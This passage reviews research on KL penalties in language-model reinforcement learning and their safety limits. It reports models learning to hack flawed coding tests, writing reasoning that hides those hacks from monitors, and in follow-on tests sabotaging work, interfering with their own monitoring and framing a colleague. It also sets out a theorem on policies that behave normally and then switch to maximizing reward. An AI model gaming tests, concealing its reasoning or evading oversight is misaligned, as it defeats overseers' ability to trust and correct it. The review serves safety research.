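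Deng and colleagues call the study preliminary, and it covers one small model and one kind of loophole. They did not try a stronger KL penalty, so the comparison shows only that a very weak one failed. The method also needs examples that don't contain the loophole, and a developer who doesn't know about the loophole may have trouble collecting them.

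## Whether closeness to a predictor makes a model predictor-like

A KL limit caps how common any one behavior can become. Some researchers have hoped that it also keeps the model similar to a text predictor, in that it does not choose its words for their effect on the world. The argument is that a base model predicts text and pursues no goal of its own, and that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty turns it into the same predictor conditioned on high reward. If so, the trained model stays predictor-like as long as its KL divergence from the base model is small.

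### Who has made the argument

Korbak and colleagues supplied the middle step by showing that the optimum of the penalized objective is a Bayesian posterior with the base model as its prior. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) bases a proposal for using advanced language models safely on the whole argument. It compares a language model to a system that predicts what a camera will show. The "camera" is the entire process that turns events in the world into internet text and then into training data. Given a prompt, a good predictor infers what state of the world would have produced that text, then predicts what would come next.

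An ideal predictor of this kind is also myopic. It makes each prediction as accurate as it can, even when a less accurate one would make later text easier to predict. It would therefore never try to turn the world into a supercomputer for making predictions, unless it was predicting an agent that would do so.

A reward can express a condition that is hard to write as a prompt. If an image earns 1 when it contains a cat and 0 otherwise, maximizing the reward amounts to conditioning on the image containing a cat. In *Interactions with other approaches*, a forum post based on the paper, Hubinger and colleagues consider the "RLHF conditioning hypothesis" that RLHF produces a conditioned predictor rather than some sort of agent. They think a KL penalty could help make the hypothesis true, but say it is very hard to know whether a fine-tuned model is still a predictor.

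A commenter on the forum version of Korbak and colleagues' paper *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference* called staying close to the original distribution "more of a hack". The commenter argued that developers who want ten different answers should reward diversity directly instead of relying on resemblance to web text, but still valued the penalty for keeping the policy exploring and slowing it down enough for the reward model to keep up.

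Another commenter replied that developers may never be able to give reliable feedback on whether a complicated statement is true, and that keeping the trained model equivalent to some conditional of the original model is then an important protection against bad feedback. The post's author traced the disagreement to what people want from a language model. Someone who wants a model to make decisions and act in the world has only practical reasons to keep it close to the base model, while someone who wants a source of knowledge and common sense may value that closeness for itself.

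### Predicting authors who have goals

According to Hubinger and colleagues, a model that predicts text well could be a loose collection of heuristics, a predictive model of the world, an agent that tries to minimize its own training loss, or a deceptive agent that predicts well only to get through training with another goal intact. They argue that pretraining is less likely to produce the deceptive agent than training on a goal such as satisfying human preferences. A model that already understands the world needs little extra machinery to aim for accurate prediction, whereas human preferences require a long specification. A deceptive agent with a simple goal therefore has less of a simplicity advantage over an honest predictor than over a model that honestly pursues human preferences. Pretraining also gives a model little reason to learn about its own situation, which deception requires,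 although they note that reinforcement learning can change this.

Even a pure predictor has to predict people who pursue goals. The training data include sales pitches, chess games and fraudulent emails, whose writers and players chose each sentence or move for its effect. Predicting such text well means reproducing those choices.

Conditioning on high reward can make these authors much more common. Suppose one in a thousand of the base model's responses imitates someone who manipulates graders and always earns the reward, while its other responses earn the reward 1% of the time. Among rewarded responses, the manipulator's share is

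$$\frac{0.001}{0.001+0.999\times0.01}=0.09.$$

The conditioned model is the predictor described in the argument. Its KL from the base model is only 4.5 nats, yet it imitates a manipulator in 9% of its responses.

The reward also doesn't determine which condition the model learns. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a reward for helpfulness fits "this is an AI pretending to be helpful" as well as it fits "this is a very helpful AI". Rewarding good reasoning has a similar problem. As AI systems become better reasoners than people, excellent reasoning becomes stronger evidence that an AI wrote the text, and that AI might be malign. They compare a model predicting such an AI to a person doing their best to mimic a malign superintelligence, whom nobody should trust either. They propose conditioning the model to predict a human reasoner, which they admit may limit its abilities.

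### Where training departs from conditioning

The target distribution is a conditioned predictor, but the trained model only approximates it and may be unable to represent it exactly. *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference* includes an example, from work by Khalifa and others, of how different the result can look. A model earned a reward of 1 for any text containing the word "Paris". A predictor conditioned on that word would write ordinary text that mentions Paris, usually once or twice. Reinforcement learning without a KL penalty instead produced a model that repeated "Paris" as often as possible, although extra mentions earned no additional reward.

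Hubinger and colleagues treat this kind of collapse onto a few outputs as a warning. RLHF models often lose variety in ways that an exact Bayesian update would not cause, so they may also differ from a conditioned predictor in more dangerous ways. But the loss of variety could make a model safer. Pretraining only lightly penalizes a model for producing text that no person would write, so a base model produces some very strange text that RLHF removes.

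The strength of the update is another difference. Hubinger and colleagues suggest setting the reward to the logarithm of $p$, a person's estimate of the probability that a response has the desired property. The target then multiplies each response's probability by

$$e^{(\ln p)/\beta}=p^{1/\beta}.$$

At β = 1 this is a Bayesian update on one observation, and at β = 0.02 it is the same as updating on that observation fifty times. The update favors a response with $p=0.9$ over one with $p=0.8$ by a factor of 1.125 at β = 1 and about 360 at β = 0.02. A weaker penalty therefore makes the result more sensitive to small errors in people's estimates. A reader of their post made a similar objection, that the penalties used in practice are too weak to correspond to an ordinary update.

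For agents, even the exact optimum can differ from the conditioned predictor, which overrates lucky outcomes, as Levine showed. Suppose an agent can take a safe action with a reward of 0.6, or a gamble that pays 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. The base model chooses each action half the time, and β = 0.1. The conditioned predictor gambles 96% of the time. The penalized policy cannot change the gamble's odds, so its optimum depends on the average rewards, 0.6 and 0.5, and it gambles only 27% of the time. This is the better decision, but the policy is now choosing actions by their average reward, and the Bayesian description no longer fits it.

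Recipes without a reference penalty do not single out a conditioned predictor at all, although on-policy training may still favor solutions near one.

### A few decisive tokens

KL divergence compares the probabilities of outputs, not how a model arrives at them. A deceptive agent that imitated the base model perfectly on every training prompt would have a KL of zero on those prompts, but could behave differently on others. Even a small, nonzero KL can accompany an important change in behavior, because a few tokens can determine what a response does.

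*The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (Zhao, Zhang et al., 2026) divides a model's reasoning into long passages that work out an answer and short decisions about whether to stop or try again. A penalty summed over tokens has hundreds of terms for each passage and only one for each decision. If training shifts every token by 0.01 nats, a 500-token passage adds 5 nats to the penalty and a decision adds 0.01. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the penalty constrains the model's wording but barely constrains its decisions.

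The difference is smaller when a decision changes a lot. Raising the chance of trying again from 1% to 99% takes 4.5 nats, about as much as shifting 450 tokens by 0.01 nats each. At β = 0.04, either change lowers the reward by 0.18. When the penalty is part of the reward, any unusual text that follows from a decision also adds to that decision's penalty. But completely reversing a decision still incurs no larger a penalty than a slight change of style, and the decision may matter far more. An agent's command to delete a file, for example, can be only a few tokens long.

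Zhao and colleagues tested their account by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to multiply four-digit by five-digit numbers. On harder problems with three-digit and nine-digit numbers, the model trained by reinforcement learning scored 34%, while a model fine-tuned on examples of self-correction scored 0%. On the hardest problems, the first model still rejected roughly half of its wrong answers, whereas the second almost never did. Reinforcement learning evidently taught better decisions, but the comparison does not show that the penalty's uneven weight was the reason, because the two models were trained by different methods.

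Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Peek at the Answer*, found a similar imbalance in a failed training run. They rewarded each response for agreeing with the most common answer in its group, whether or not that answer was correct. The easiest way to earn this reward is to give the same answer every time, and over a long run the model did so, even across different problems. Its accuracy fell nearly to zero while its overall KL stayed low. The KL on the answer tokens rose sharply, while the KL on the reasoning tokens grew much more slowly.

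A KL penalty summed over tokens provably favors changing only the short answer over changing the reasoning as well, because fewer tokens add to the penalty. If a model always gives an answer that the reference model gives once in a thousand responses, this adds less than 0.007 nats per token, averaged over a 1,000-token response. A developer could easily overlook an increase that small.

The reward probably did more than the penalty to concentrate the change, since the reward depended only on the answer. When Ye and colleagues excluded the answer tokens from the update, training remained stable. Giving those tokens a quarter of their usual weight in the reward's gradient also worked, but performance declined gradually at half weight and collapsed quickly at three-quarters.

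### A predictor can differ from the people it imitates

In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) question whether closeness to a predictor is the right goal. Developers who add a KL penalty want the policy to behave like people they trust, but they measure its distance from a model that only predicts those people.

KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality, so a policy close to the predictor is not necessarily close to the people it predicts. Suppose the trusted people never take a certain harmful action, while a base model trained on their behavior gives it a probability of 1%. Pretraining makes KL(people‖base) small, in this case 0.01 nats. A policy identical to the base model has zero KL from it, but KL(policy‖people) is infinite because the policy sometimes takes the harmful action, which has zero probability under the people's behavior.

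In unfamiliar situations, a careful predictor will mistakenly give some probability to actions people would never take, because it has no data on what people do there and cannot rule much out. Reinforcement learning can then find whichever of those actions earns the most reward and make it common.

Other measures of distance can be worse than KL. Cohen and colleagues show that under a limit on total variation, only the actions that maximize expected reward gain probability. A limit of 1%, for instance, lets the policy move 1% of its probability to the highest-reward action even if the trusted people would never take it. A finite KL at least rules out any action that has zero probability under the reference.

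### Switching after an unprecedented event

Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian predictor called a Solomonoff inductor. Its prediction is a weighted average of the predictions of every program that could have generated the data so far. A program of $\ell$ bits starts with a weight of $2^{-\ell}$, so short programs start with far more weight than long ones, and the inductor updates these weights as data arrive.

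Take any event $E$ that has never happened before, such as the agent's first email to a particular address. For every program in the mixture, there is another that makes the same predictions until $E$ happens, then switches to maximizing reward. The second program is longer by at most

$$\Delta=K(U)+K(E)+K\big(v\,\xi(h)\big)+d$$

bits. Here $K$ is the length of the shortest program that computes something, $U$ is the reward function, and $v$ is how much reward the switched policy should obtain. The factor $\xi(h)$ is the probability that the predictor gives to the history $h$ so far, which the search for a good policy needs as an input. The constant $d$ covers the code for the search and the switch.

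The two programs make identical predictions until $E$ happens, so the data before then cannot change their relative weight. Each switching program therefore still has at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of its partner's weight when $E$ happens, and the switching programs together hold at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the total. The predictor then gives any sequence of reward-maximizing actions at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the probability that the maximizer gives it. A policy that behaves like the predictor until $E$ and maximizes reward afterward therefore has a total KL of less than $\Delta$ bits, or $0.69\,\Delta$ nats.

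This bound does not depend on how long the policy maximizes reward, or directly on how much training data the predictor has seen. More data help only because more simple events will already have occurred, so the next new one takes more bits to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet occurred grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. A patient policy can also imitate the predictor until a simple event occurs, which adds nothing to the KL divergence.

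The theorem matters for safety only if near-maximal reward is dangerous. Cohen and colleagues think it often is, because an advanced agent might get that reward by taking control of its own reward and stopping people from interfering.

The remaining protection depends on the size of Δ, which they do not estimate, although they call $d$ small. If the extra code took 1,000 bits, about as much as 125 characters of text, the KL would be at most 693 nats. A strict cap on an agent's total KL could prevent such a switch. An average limit of 0.01 nats per token would not, because an agent that kept its KL near zero for about 70,000 tokens could then switch without exceeding the average.

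### How far the theorem applies to real models

No computer can run a Solomonoff inductor, and a language model's training does not consider every possible program. A real base model may assign a probability far below $2^{-\Delta}$ to "behave normally, then maximize reward", especially if it cannot plan well enough to do this. The theorem also proves only that a high-reward policy with a small KL divergence from the predictor exists. A training algorithm that learns from its own samples might never find it.

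Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm is unrealistic, but argue that Solomonoff induction represents extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, so its failure is a reason to worry about real systems as they become more careful. Their argument is therefore a reason not to assume that better prediction will make the penalty safer, but it does not show when an actual model would fail.

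### A teacher that learns to say nothing

They looked for a milder version of the effect with Mixtral-8x7B, an open base model. The agent wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, and the unmodified base model wrote the student's. After each student reply, an automatic classifier scored how positive it was from 0 to 1, and the agent received this score as its reward. An episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens.

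Cohen and colleagues first tried an ordinary KL penalty but could not find a good strength. A weak penalty stopped constraining the agent once it found a rewarding strategy, and a strong one kept it from learning at all. They therefore built a network that could not exceed a fixed total KL budget per episode and that determined how much of the remaining budget to use at each token. They trained agents with budgets of 10 and 20 nats.

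With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student usually answered silence with silence, and an empty reply counts as neutral and earns a reward of 0.5, so the teacher could fit many of these exchanges into one episode. It also switched from double to single spacing between lines to fit in more. It used most of its budget near the beginning, because once the transcript contained several empty lines, the base model assigned high probability to more of them, and continuing used almost none of the budget. With 10 nats, the teacher used nearly all its budget in the same way but only partly succeeded.

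Cohen and colleagues then extended the episodes to 512 tokens with the same total KL budgets, which halved the KL available per token. The teacher's share of empty replies stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats and rose with 20, though it should have fallen if the average KL per token determined how strange the behavior was. They therefore advise developers to watch the total KL.

In pairwise comparisons, GPT-3.5 rated the base model's transcripts better than the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time and better than the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time. It rated the 10-nat agent's transcripts better than the 20-nat agent's 82% of the time. The stricter 10-nat limit therefore reduced the damage but did not prevent it.

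Cohen and colleagues conclude that the agent's silence is probably also unlike the people in the training data, which would put the agent more than 10 nats from real conversations even though it is within 10 nats of the base model. Ten nats can make an event certain only if it already happens at least once in about 22,000 episodes. They doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to a student who has just said "I didn't want to bother you". This is a guess, and the conclusion also depends on how often the agent stays silent. If it did so in only half its episodes, 10 nats would be enough even if such silence occurred in only one in two billion real conversations.

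A commenter on the LessWrong post of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* suspected that strange outputs with a low KL would still look strange in a short summary. For example, the summary "The teacher never speaks" describes an obvious anomaly, even if each empty line is likely given the ones before it. Comparing summaries might catch behavior that a token-by-token penalty misses, though the commenter noted that this would need testing.

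The experiment supports only part of the theory. The theorem's policy is simple because it maximizes reward, whereas silence is simple for a different reason, though the base model readily continues it. Base models also tend to repeat themselves, which could explain the low KL penalty for silence without Bayesian caution.

The teacher example shows how a model can be predictor-like at almost every token and still follow a strategy selected for its consequences. Reinforcement learning determined which pattern the model started, and the base model's ordinary predictions continued it. Cohen and colleagues did not measure whether their agents became more goal-directed as the KL budget grew. Neither Zhao and colleagues nor Ye and colleagues measured this as KL rose in their runs. One test would be to replace the student with one who reacts badly to silence. A teacher that was only continuing a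 pattern would stay silent, while one that chose its behavior for its effect on the student would start to speak.

### Quantilizers and pessimistic imitation

Cohen and colleagues mention quantilizers, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, as a closely related approach. A quantilizer ranks the base model's possible outputs by expected reward and samples at random from the top fraction $q$, in proportion to the base model's probabilities. No output can become more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was under the base model. With $q=0.01$, the KL from the base model is 4.6 nats, and an event with a probability of one in a million can rise to at most one in ten thousand. With only a KL cap of 4.6 nats, the probability of that event could rise to 38%.

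Like chi-squared penalties, a quantilizer's strict limit also restricts useful behavior. At $q=0.01$, a success rate of one in a thousand can rise to at most 10%. A quantilizer also relies on the base model, so if the base model gives a harmful action far more probability than people do, the quantilizer starts from that inflated probability.

Cohen and colleagues propose changing the predictor instead. Their pessimistic imitator keeps a set of plausible models of the trusted person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose one model gives three actions probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.6, 0.4 and 0. The imitator uses 0.6, 0.2 and 0. These add up to 0.8, and the remaining 0.2 is the probability that it asks a person for help.

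If the set includes a correct model of the person, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person does. The policy's KL from the imitator is then at least as large as its KL from the person, so capping the KL from the imitator also caps the KL from the person. Without this condition, a policy close to the imitator could be far from the person even if the imitator were close to the person, because KL doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality. The cap also rules out any action that the person would never take.

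The imitator has to keep even models with very little weight so that the set is likely to include a correct one. The more models it keeps, the more they disagree and the more often it asks for help. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda proved in earlier work that the sum of the cubed help probabilities over all time is finite. Requests therefore become rare eventually, but the result allows a slow decline. For example, the help probability could fall only slightly faster than one over the cube root of the number of actions, in which case the imitator could still be asking for help about once per hundred actions after a million actions.

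In the worst case, the plausible models disagree so much that every action has a probability of zero, and the agent can only ask for help. Staying close to human behavior could also limit an agent that might otherwise do much better than people. The largest obstacle is that nobody knows how to build the imitator efficiently. Cohen and colleagues suggest that several separately trained models might approximate it, but they hesitate to endorse this where mistakes could be catastrophic, because the same possibility might be missing from all of them.

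## Misbehavior and readable reasoning with and without the penalty

An ordinary KL penalty often fails to stop reward hacking, but it can change what a model writes before it hacks. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes training Llama-3.1-8B against a weak judge, a language model that scored its responses, with the penalty coefficient β set to 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 or 0.1. Evaluation with a stronger judge showed similar reward hacking at every setting.

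### From reward hacking to wider misbehavior

Reward hacking can also lead a model to misbehave in unrelated situations, an effect that researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to hack coding environments that the company had used in its real training. The models then misbehaved in unrelated tests, for example by sabotaging work and cooperating with malicious users.

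Golechha, Black and Bloom of UK AISI repeated the experiment in 2026 with the open models Olmo 3 (7 and 32 billion parameters) and OpenAI's GPT-OSS (20 and 120 billion). They used programming problems whose automatic tests had three known flaws. The prompt described the flaws and told the model not to exploit them. They set β to 0, 0.005 and 0.02, and all four models learned to hack under most of these settings. On the larger Olmo model, a lower β led to hacking more consistently.

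Penalties this small unsurprisingly failed to prevent hacking. With the penalty in the reward and β = 0.02, a model that goes from hacking once in 100,000 attempts to hacking every time loses only 0.23 in reward, while passing the tests earned 4.

Misalignment was low even in the runs that showed the most of it, where the rate averaged between 4.0% and 6.4% over a set of tests. Most of this came from two tests, in which a model could interfere with the monitoring of its own behavior or frame a colleague. For the smaller Olmo model, the average was 4.0% without the penalty and 4.3% at β = 0.02.

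In another version, the models learned about the flaws from synthetic documents before reinforcement learning, and β was zero throughout. Neither GPT-OSS model learned to hack. Two runs of the smaller Olmo model that differed only in their random seed framed the colleague 65% and 39% of the time. Because results vary this much between seeds, comparing single runs gives little evidence about how β affects misalignment.

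### Hacks missing from the reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers can have a second model read this text for signs of misbehavior, but this works only if the reasoning is faithful, meaning it matches what the model then does. During the replication, the researchers noticed that the reasoning seemed less faithful in runs with a KL penalty.

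UK AISI followed this up in June 2026 by training Olmo-3-32B with and without the penalty, using three random seeds. The starting model could solve fewer than 2% of the problems, so hacking was nearly the only way to earn the reward. The models learned to hack in both conditions. Those trained without the penalty discussed the hack in their reasoning, while those trained with it usually described an honest attempt at the problem but submitted code that hacked the tests.

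Qwen-2.5-32B, which the researchers trained with one seed, showed a smaller change. The unfaithful share of its reasoning rose from about 70% without the penalty to nearly 100% with it, so the penalty is not the only cause of unfaithful reasoning. The researchers suspect that the share was already high without the penalty because Qwen had earlier been trained on correct solutions to similar problems.

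Two remedies reduced unfaithful reasoning. The first applied the penalty only to the final output, not to the reasoning, and about halved the rate. The second kept the full penalty but subtracted 0.5 from the reward whenever a judge found the reasoning unfaithful. Almost all of the reasoning was then faithful, but the same judge measured the result, so the model may partly have learned to satisfy that judge.

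Models that hacked with faithful reasoning showed about three times as much misalignment on the earlier tests as models that hacked without it. This was true both without a KL penalty and with the full penalty plus the reward for faithfulness, so the difference seems to depend on the reasoning rather than the penalty. UK AISI suggests that models learn the misbehavior more deeply when they reason their way to a hack, and may only memorize it when they don't. Developers would then face a trade-off, because the models that are easier to monitor would also be more misaligned.

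The evidence for this trade-off is weak. Even when tripled, a rate of a few percent amounts to a small number of responses. In the earlier runs of the smaller Olmo model, the penalty also made the reasoning much less faithful, but the misalignment rates with and without it were almost equal.

### How the penalty acts on reasoning

Suppose the reward $r$ depends only on the final output $o$. When the penalty is part of the reward, the total for a response is

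$$r(o)-\beta\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{reasoning}}\log\rho_t-\beta\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{output}}\log\rho_t,$$

where $\rho_t$ is the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference's at token $t$. The middle term lowers the total when the reasoning contains tokens that are unlikely under the reference model. It is therefore an unstated reward for familiar-looking reasoning, even if the developers never meant to reward the reasoning at all. Here, familiar reasoning was an honest attempt to solve the problem.

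According to UK AISI, the effect depends on whether the model needs to reason about a hack to carry it out. If it does, the reward reinforces reasoning that describes the hack, which should outweigh a small penalty. If it doesn't, the reasoning has no effect on the reward, and the penalty pulls it back toward the reference model's usual text. Consistent with this, the KL divergence on reasoning tokens was much lower in the runs with unfaithful reasoning.

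However, a policy that exactly maximizes the penalized objective may still describe its hacks in its reasoning. Suppose 5 in 100,000 of the reference model's responses describe a hack and then carry it out, and 1 in 100,000 hacks after reasoning that doesn't mention it. Both kinds earn the same reward, so the target distribution keeps the five-to-one ratio at every β, and the reasoning describes five out of six hacks. Unfaithful reasoning dominates the target only if the reference model usually doesn't describe the hack in the rare cases where it hacks. This is plausible for a model that has learned to reason honestly and has a prompt telling it not to hack.

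Training may also miss the target, because the penalty resists a sudden hack at only a few tokens but resists rewritten reasoning at many.

Google has reported a related effect from direct pressure on reasoning. Its safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that was not part of any production model. The share of reward hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4% during training. In a comparable run where the reward could not depend on the reasoning, the rate at which the model mentioned hacking stayed roughly constant. This supports the idea that rewarding the form of the reasoning can make it less informative, although the pressure did not come from a KL penalty.

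Exempting the reasoning from the penalty may have been only a partial remedy, because pressure on outputs can also affect the reasoning. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* identifies two ways this can happen when developers reward safe-looking outputs. The model may generalize and make its reasoning look safe too, or training may reinforce safe-looking reasoning because it makes safe-looking outputs more likely. The first applies more readily to a KL penalty on outputs, since a penalty computed separately for each token gives earlier tokens no credit for their effect on later ones.

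### How far the result extends

These experiments used only three hacks, each of which worked on every problem, so a model could memorize them. Hacks that differ from task to task might require reasoning. The largest model in the follow-up had 32 billion parameters. The problems were almost impossible to solve without a hack, whereas many problems in ordinary training are solvable, so the reward there also reinforces useful reasoning.

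Measuring faithfulness is also difficult. The replication's training plots show counts of words related to hacking, which might also appear in reasoning that rejects hacking. The follow-up used a language model as the judge, which can take context into account but can also make mistakes.

A reader of the replication post tested one of the released models by deleting all of its reasoning and letting it continue. The model still hacked in all 20 samples, and it carried out the hack correctly even though it failed badly at solving the actual problem. The hack evidently no longer depended on the reasoning, which is the condition under which the proposed mechanism should operate. This also means that the reasoning did not contain a hidden plan. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) makes the broader point that rewarding correct answers does not ensure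 that a model's answers depend on its written reasoning.

More capable models may meet this condition more often. UK AISI gave Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini tasks with known flaws and found that the models could almost always come up with the hack without writing any reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that base models that predict text better also solve more problems without written reasoning, and that reinforcement learning can increase a model's control over what its reasoning contains. OpenAI calls its measures of both abilities imperfect but expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning.

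In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they expected. Nobody outside the closed labs can tell how much KL penalties contribute to this trend.

### Whether unanchored reasoning stays readable

Removing the penalty may help keep reasoning faithful, but the reasoning could drift into text that people cannot read, because a reward for correct answers does not require ordinary language. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) proves that such a reward places no upper limit on this drift, whereas supervised fine-tuning does. The paper measures drift as the forward KL from human writing to the model, $\mathrm{KL}(\text{human}\,\|\,\pi)$.

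Sullivan and Koller also prove that any cap on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach, and suggest that keeping reasoning readable may therefore lower performance. They acknowledge that they do not establish how steep this trade-off is, and the loss could be small. If people solve a problem half the time, a model could write their correct solutions 99.9% of the time and their wrong ones 0.1% of the time. Its drift would be 2.76 nats, and every response would still be something a person might write. A cap at that level would lower accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points.

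Forward KL is also an awkward measure of readability, because it would be infinite for a model that wrote only clear English but never used one common word. Reverse KL from human writing would better measure loss of readability.

Sullivan and Koller then trained three small base models on grade-school mathematics problems with DAPO, which has no reference penalty, and with supervised fine-tuning. To measure readability, they gave other small models part of the reasoning without the question and checked how well those models predicted the answer the reasoning led to.

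| Model | Accuracy before training | After reinforcement learning | After supervised fine-tuning | Readability with reinforcement learning, compared with fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2% | 23% | 32% | Lower |
| Gemma 3 1B | 1% | 12% | 24% | Lower |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 20% | 79% | 63% | About the same |

Sullivan and Koller still found the differences in readability when they compared checkpoints with similar accuracy. Qwen could already solve many of the problems but kept writing after its answer, so much of its gain came from learning to stop. They conclude that drift arises when a model has to discover new behavior. But they tested three models on one dataset, so other differences between the models could also explain the pattern.

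Llama and Gemma models from different reinforcement learning runs were also worse at following one another's reasoning than fine-tuned models were. If larger models behave the same way, a model trained on the same tasks may not be a reliable monitor.

Reports about frontier models describe stranger language. In *人类，越来越难理解AI* ("Humans Find AI Increasingly Hard to Understand"), Techno 之王 (2026) reports that Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research saw words such as "vantage", "illusions" and "marinade" become far more common in a model's reasoning than in normal English as training progressed. Schoen estimated that the words kept roughly their usual meaning a third of the time and were too vague to interpret the rest of the time. He attributes this to the absence of any pressure to write standard English.

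A commenter on *the unintelligibility is ours notes on chain of thought* gives a similar explanation for strings of repeated words in the reasoning of OpenAI's o3. The commenter argues that the repetition is more likely to be aimless drift, because repeating a word is not an efficient shorthand.

Some apparent drift probably comes from a faulty setup for running the model. An earlier test found much of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning illegible. *r1 cot illegibility revisited* repeated the test with the model running on another company's servers. The judge gave no response an illegibility score above 5, while the worst cases in the earlier test had scored 7 or more. The model also answered more questions correctly. The researcher who ran the earlier test accepted that a faulty setup had probably affected the results.

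According to *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026), reasoning often becomes easier to monitor early in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, then stops improving or gets worse as training continues. Short experiments could therefore miss any later decline.

None of this evidence on readability comes from comparing otherwise identical runs with and without a reference penalty. R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning despite having a penalty, but the penalty was very weak and the reference model changed during training. A stronger penalty toward a fixed model would presumably keep the wording more familiar. However, the hacking experiments showed that familiar wording can still misrepresent what the model does.

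Developers can instead add a training stage that rewards reasoning for carrying information about the model's own output, as *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes. This stage requires no labels or judge, so the model does not learn to satisfy a particular monitor. The researchers deliberately made three models' reasoning harder to monitor, and the extra stage improved monitoring in all three. However, a private code could in principle also carry information about the output, so this reward alone does not guarantee that people can read the reasoning.

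## Anchoring to a safety-trained model

Developers often apply reinforcement learning for mathematics or coding to a model they have already trained to refuse harmful requests. If the reward measures only correct answers, it does not favor keeping those refusals. Developers can add a KL penalty toward the safety-trained model as a safeguard, but training computes it only on the training prompts. If those prompts are all mathematics problems, the penalty places no direct limit on how the policy answers a request for help with a burglary.

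The KL penalty preserves refusals only if the reference model refuses. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda et al., 2024) tested Llama-2-7B on 330 harmful instructions. The base model gave harmful answers to 69% of them and the chat version to none. Anchoring to the base model would therefore pull a policy toward complying with harmful instructions.

### How little divergence a lost refusal takes

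Suppose the reference complies with a particular harmful request 1% of the time. By the bound on how common an event can become, raising that to 50% takes at least

$$0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.01}+0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.99}=1.61\text{ nats}$$

on that prompt. A mathematics solution of 1,000 tokens uses six times as much if each token diverges by 0.01 nats.

Adding the harmful request to the training prompts would let the penalty act on it, but only weakly. At β = 0.001, raising the probability of compliance from 1% to 50% lowers the reward by 0.0016, so even a small reward for compliance would outweigh the penalty. If no reward favors compliance, the penalty only has to counter the side effects of updates on other prompts, and a small β might be enough.

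A KL penalty computed only on math prompts could still protect refusals indirectly, because the same parameters produce both kinds of answer. For example, limiting a general change in style might also keep the model from changing how it begins its answers to harmful requests. Experiments are needed to measure how much this helps.

### Safety before and after training on verifiable rewards

The most direct case that reinforcement learning preserves safety comes from Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*. They group the possible responses to a prompt into "token paths" and assume that each path $r$ has a fixed chance $g(r)$ of being correct and a fixed chance $s(r)$ of being safe. The target distribution then changes the safety rate by

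$$\mathbb{E}_{p_\beta}[s]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[s]=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}(s,w)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[w]},\qquad w=e^{g/\beta}.$$

If correctness and safety are independent under the reference model, the covariance is zero and the safety rate stays the same. Otherwise, it changes by at most $\sqrt{\chi^2(p_\beta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$.

These results describe the exact optimum on each prompt in the objective. They do not cover harmful prompts that training leaves out, because the objective does not constrain the policy on those prompts. The second bound is also loose. If the reference solves a problem 10% of the time and β is very small, the chi-squared divergence is 9 and the bound on the change in the safety rate is 3, although no rate can change by more than 1.

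In their experiments, Cho and colleagues gave Qwen2.5 models 1,418 harmful prompts from five collections before and after training, and a classifier judged the answers. On average, reinforcement learning lowered the rate of harmful answers by 3.2 percentage points, while supervised fine-tuning raised it by about 25. Pooling the five collections for each model gives a less reassuring picture:

| Starting model | Further training | Harmful answers before | After |
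|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (base) | Reinforcement learning, mathematics | 26.0% | 28.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GRPO, mathematics | 59.8% | 51.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | REINFORCE++, mathematics | 59.8% | 39.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | GRPO, coding | 14.5% | 15.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | GRPO, mathematics | 14.5% | 16.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | GRPO, mathematics | 9.8% | 13.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised fine-tuning (OpenThinker) | 9.8% | 25.0% |
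| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised fine-tuning (s1.1) | 9.8% | 44.1% |

The average improvement comes entirely from the two runs that started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had few guardrails to lose. The rate of harmful answers rose slightly in all three runs that started from instruct models. For the 32B model, nearly all of the increase came from the largest collection, BeaverTails, where the rate rose from 9.9% to 15.7%. The results support the claim that reinforcement learning erodes safety much less than fine-tuning on worked reasoning does, but they don't show that it leaves safety intact.

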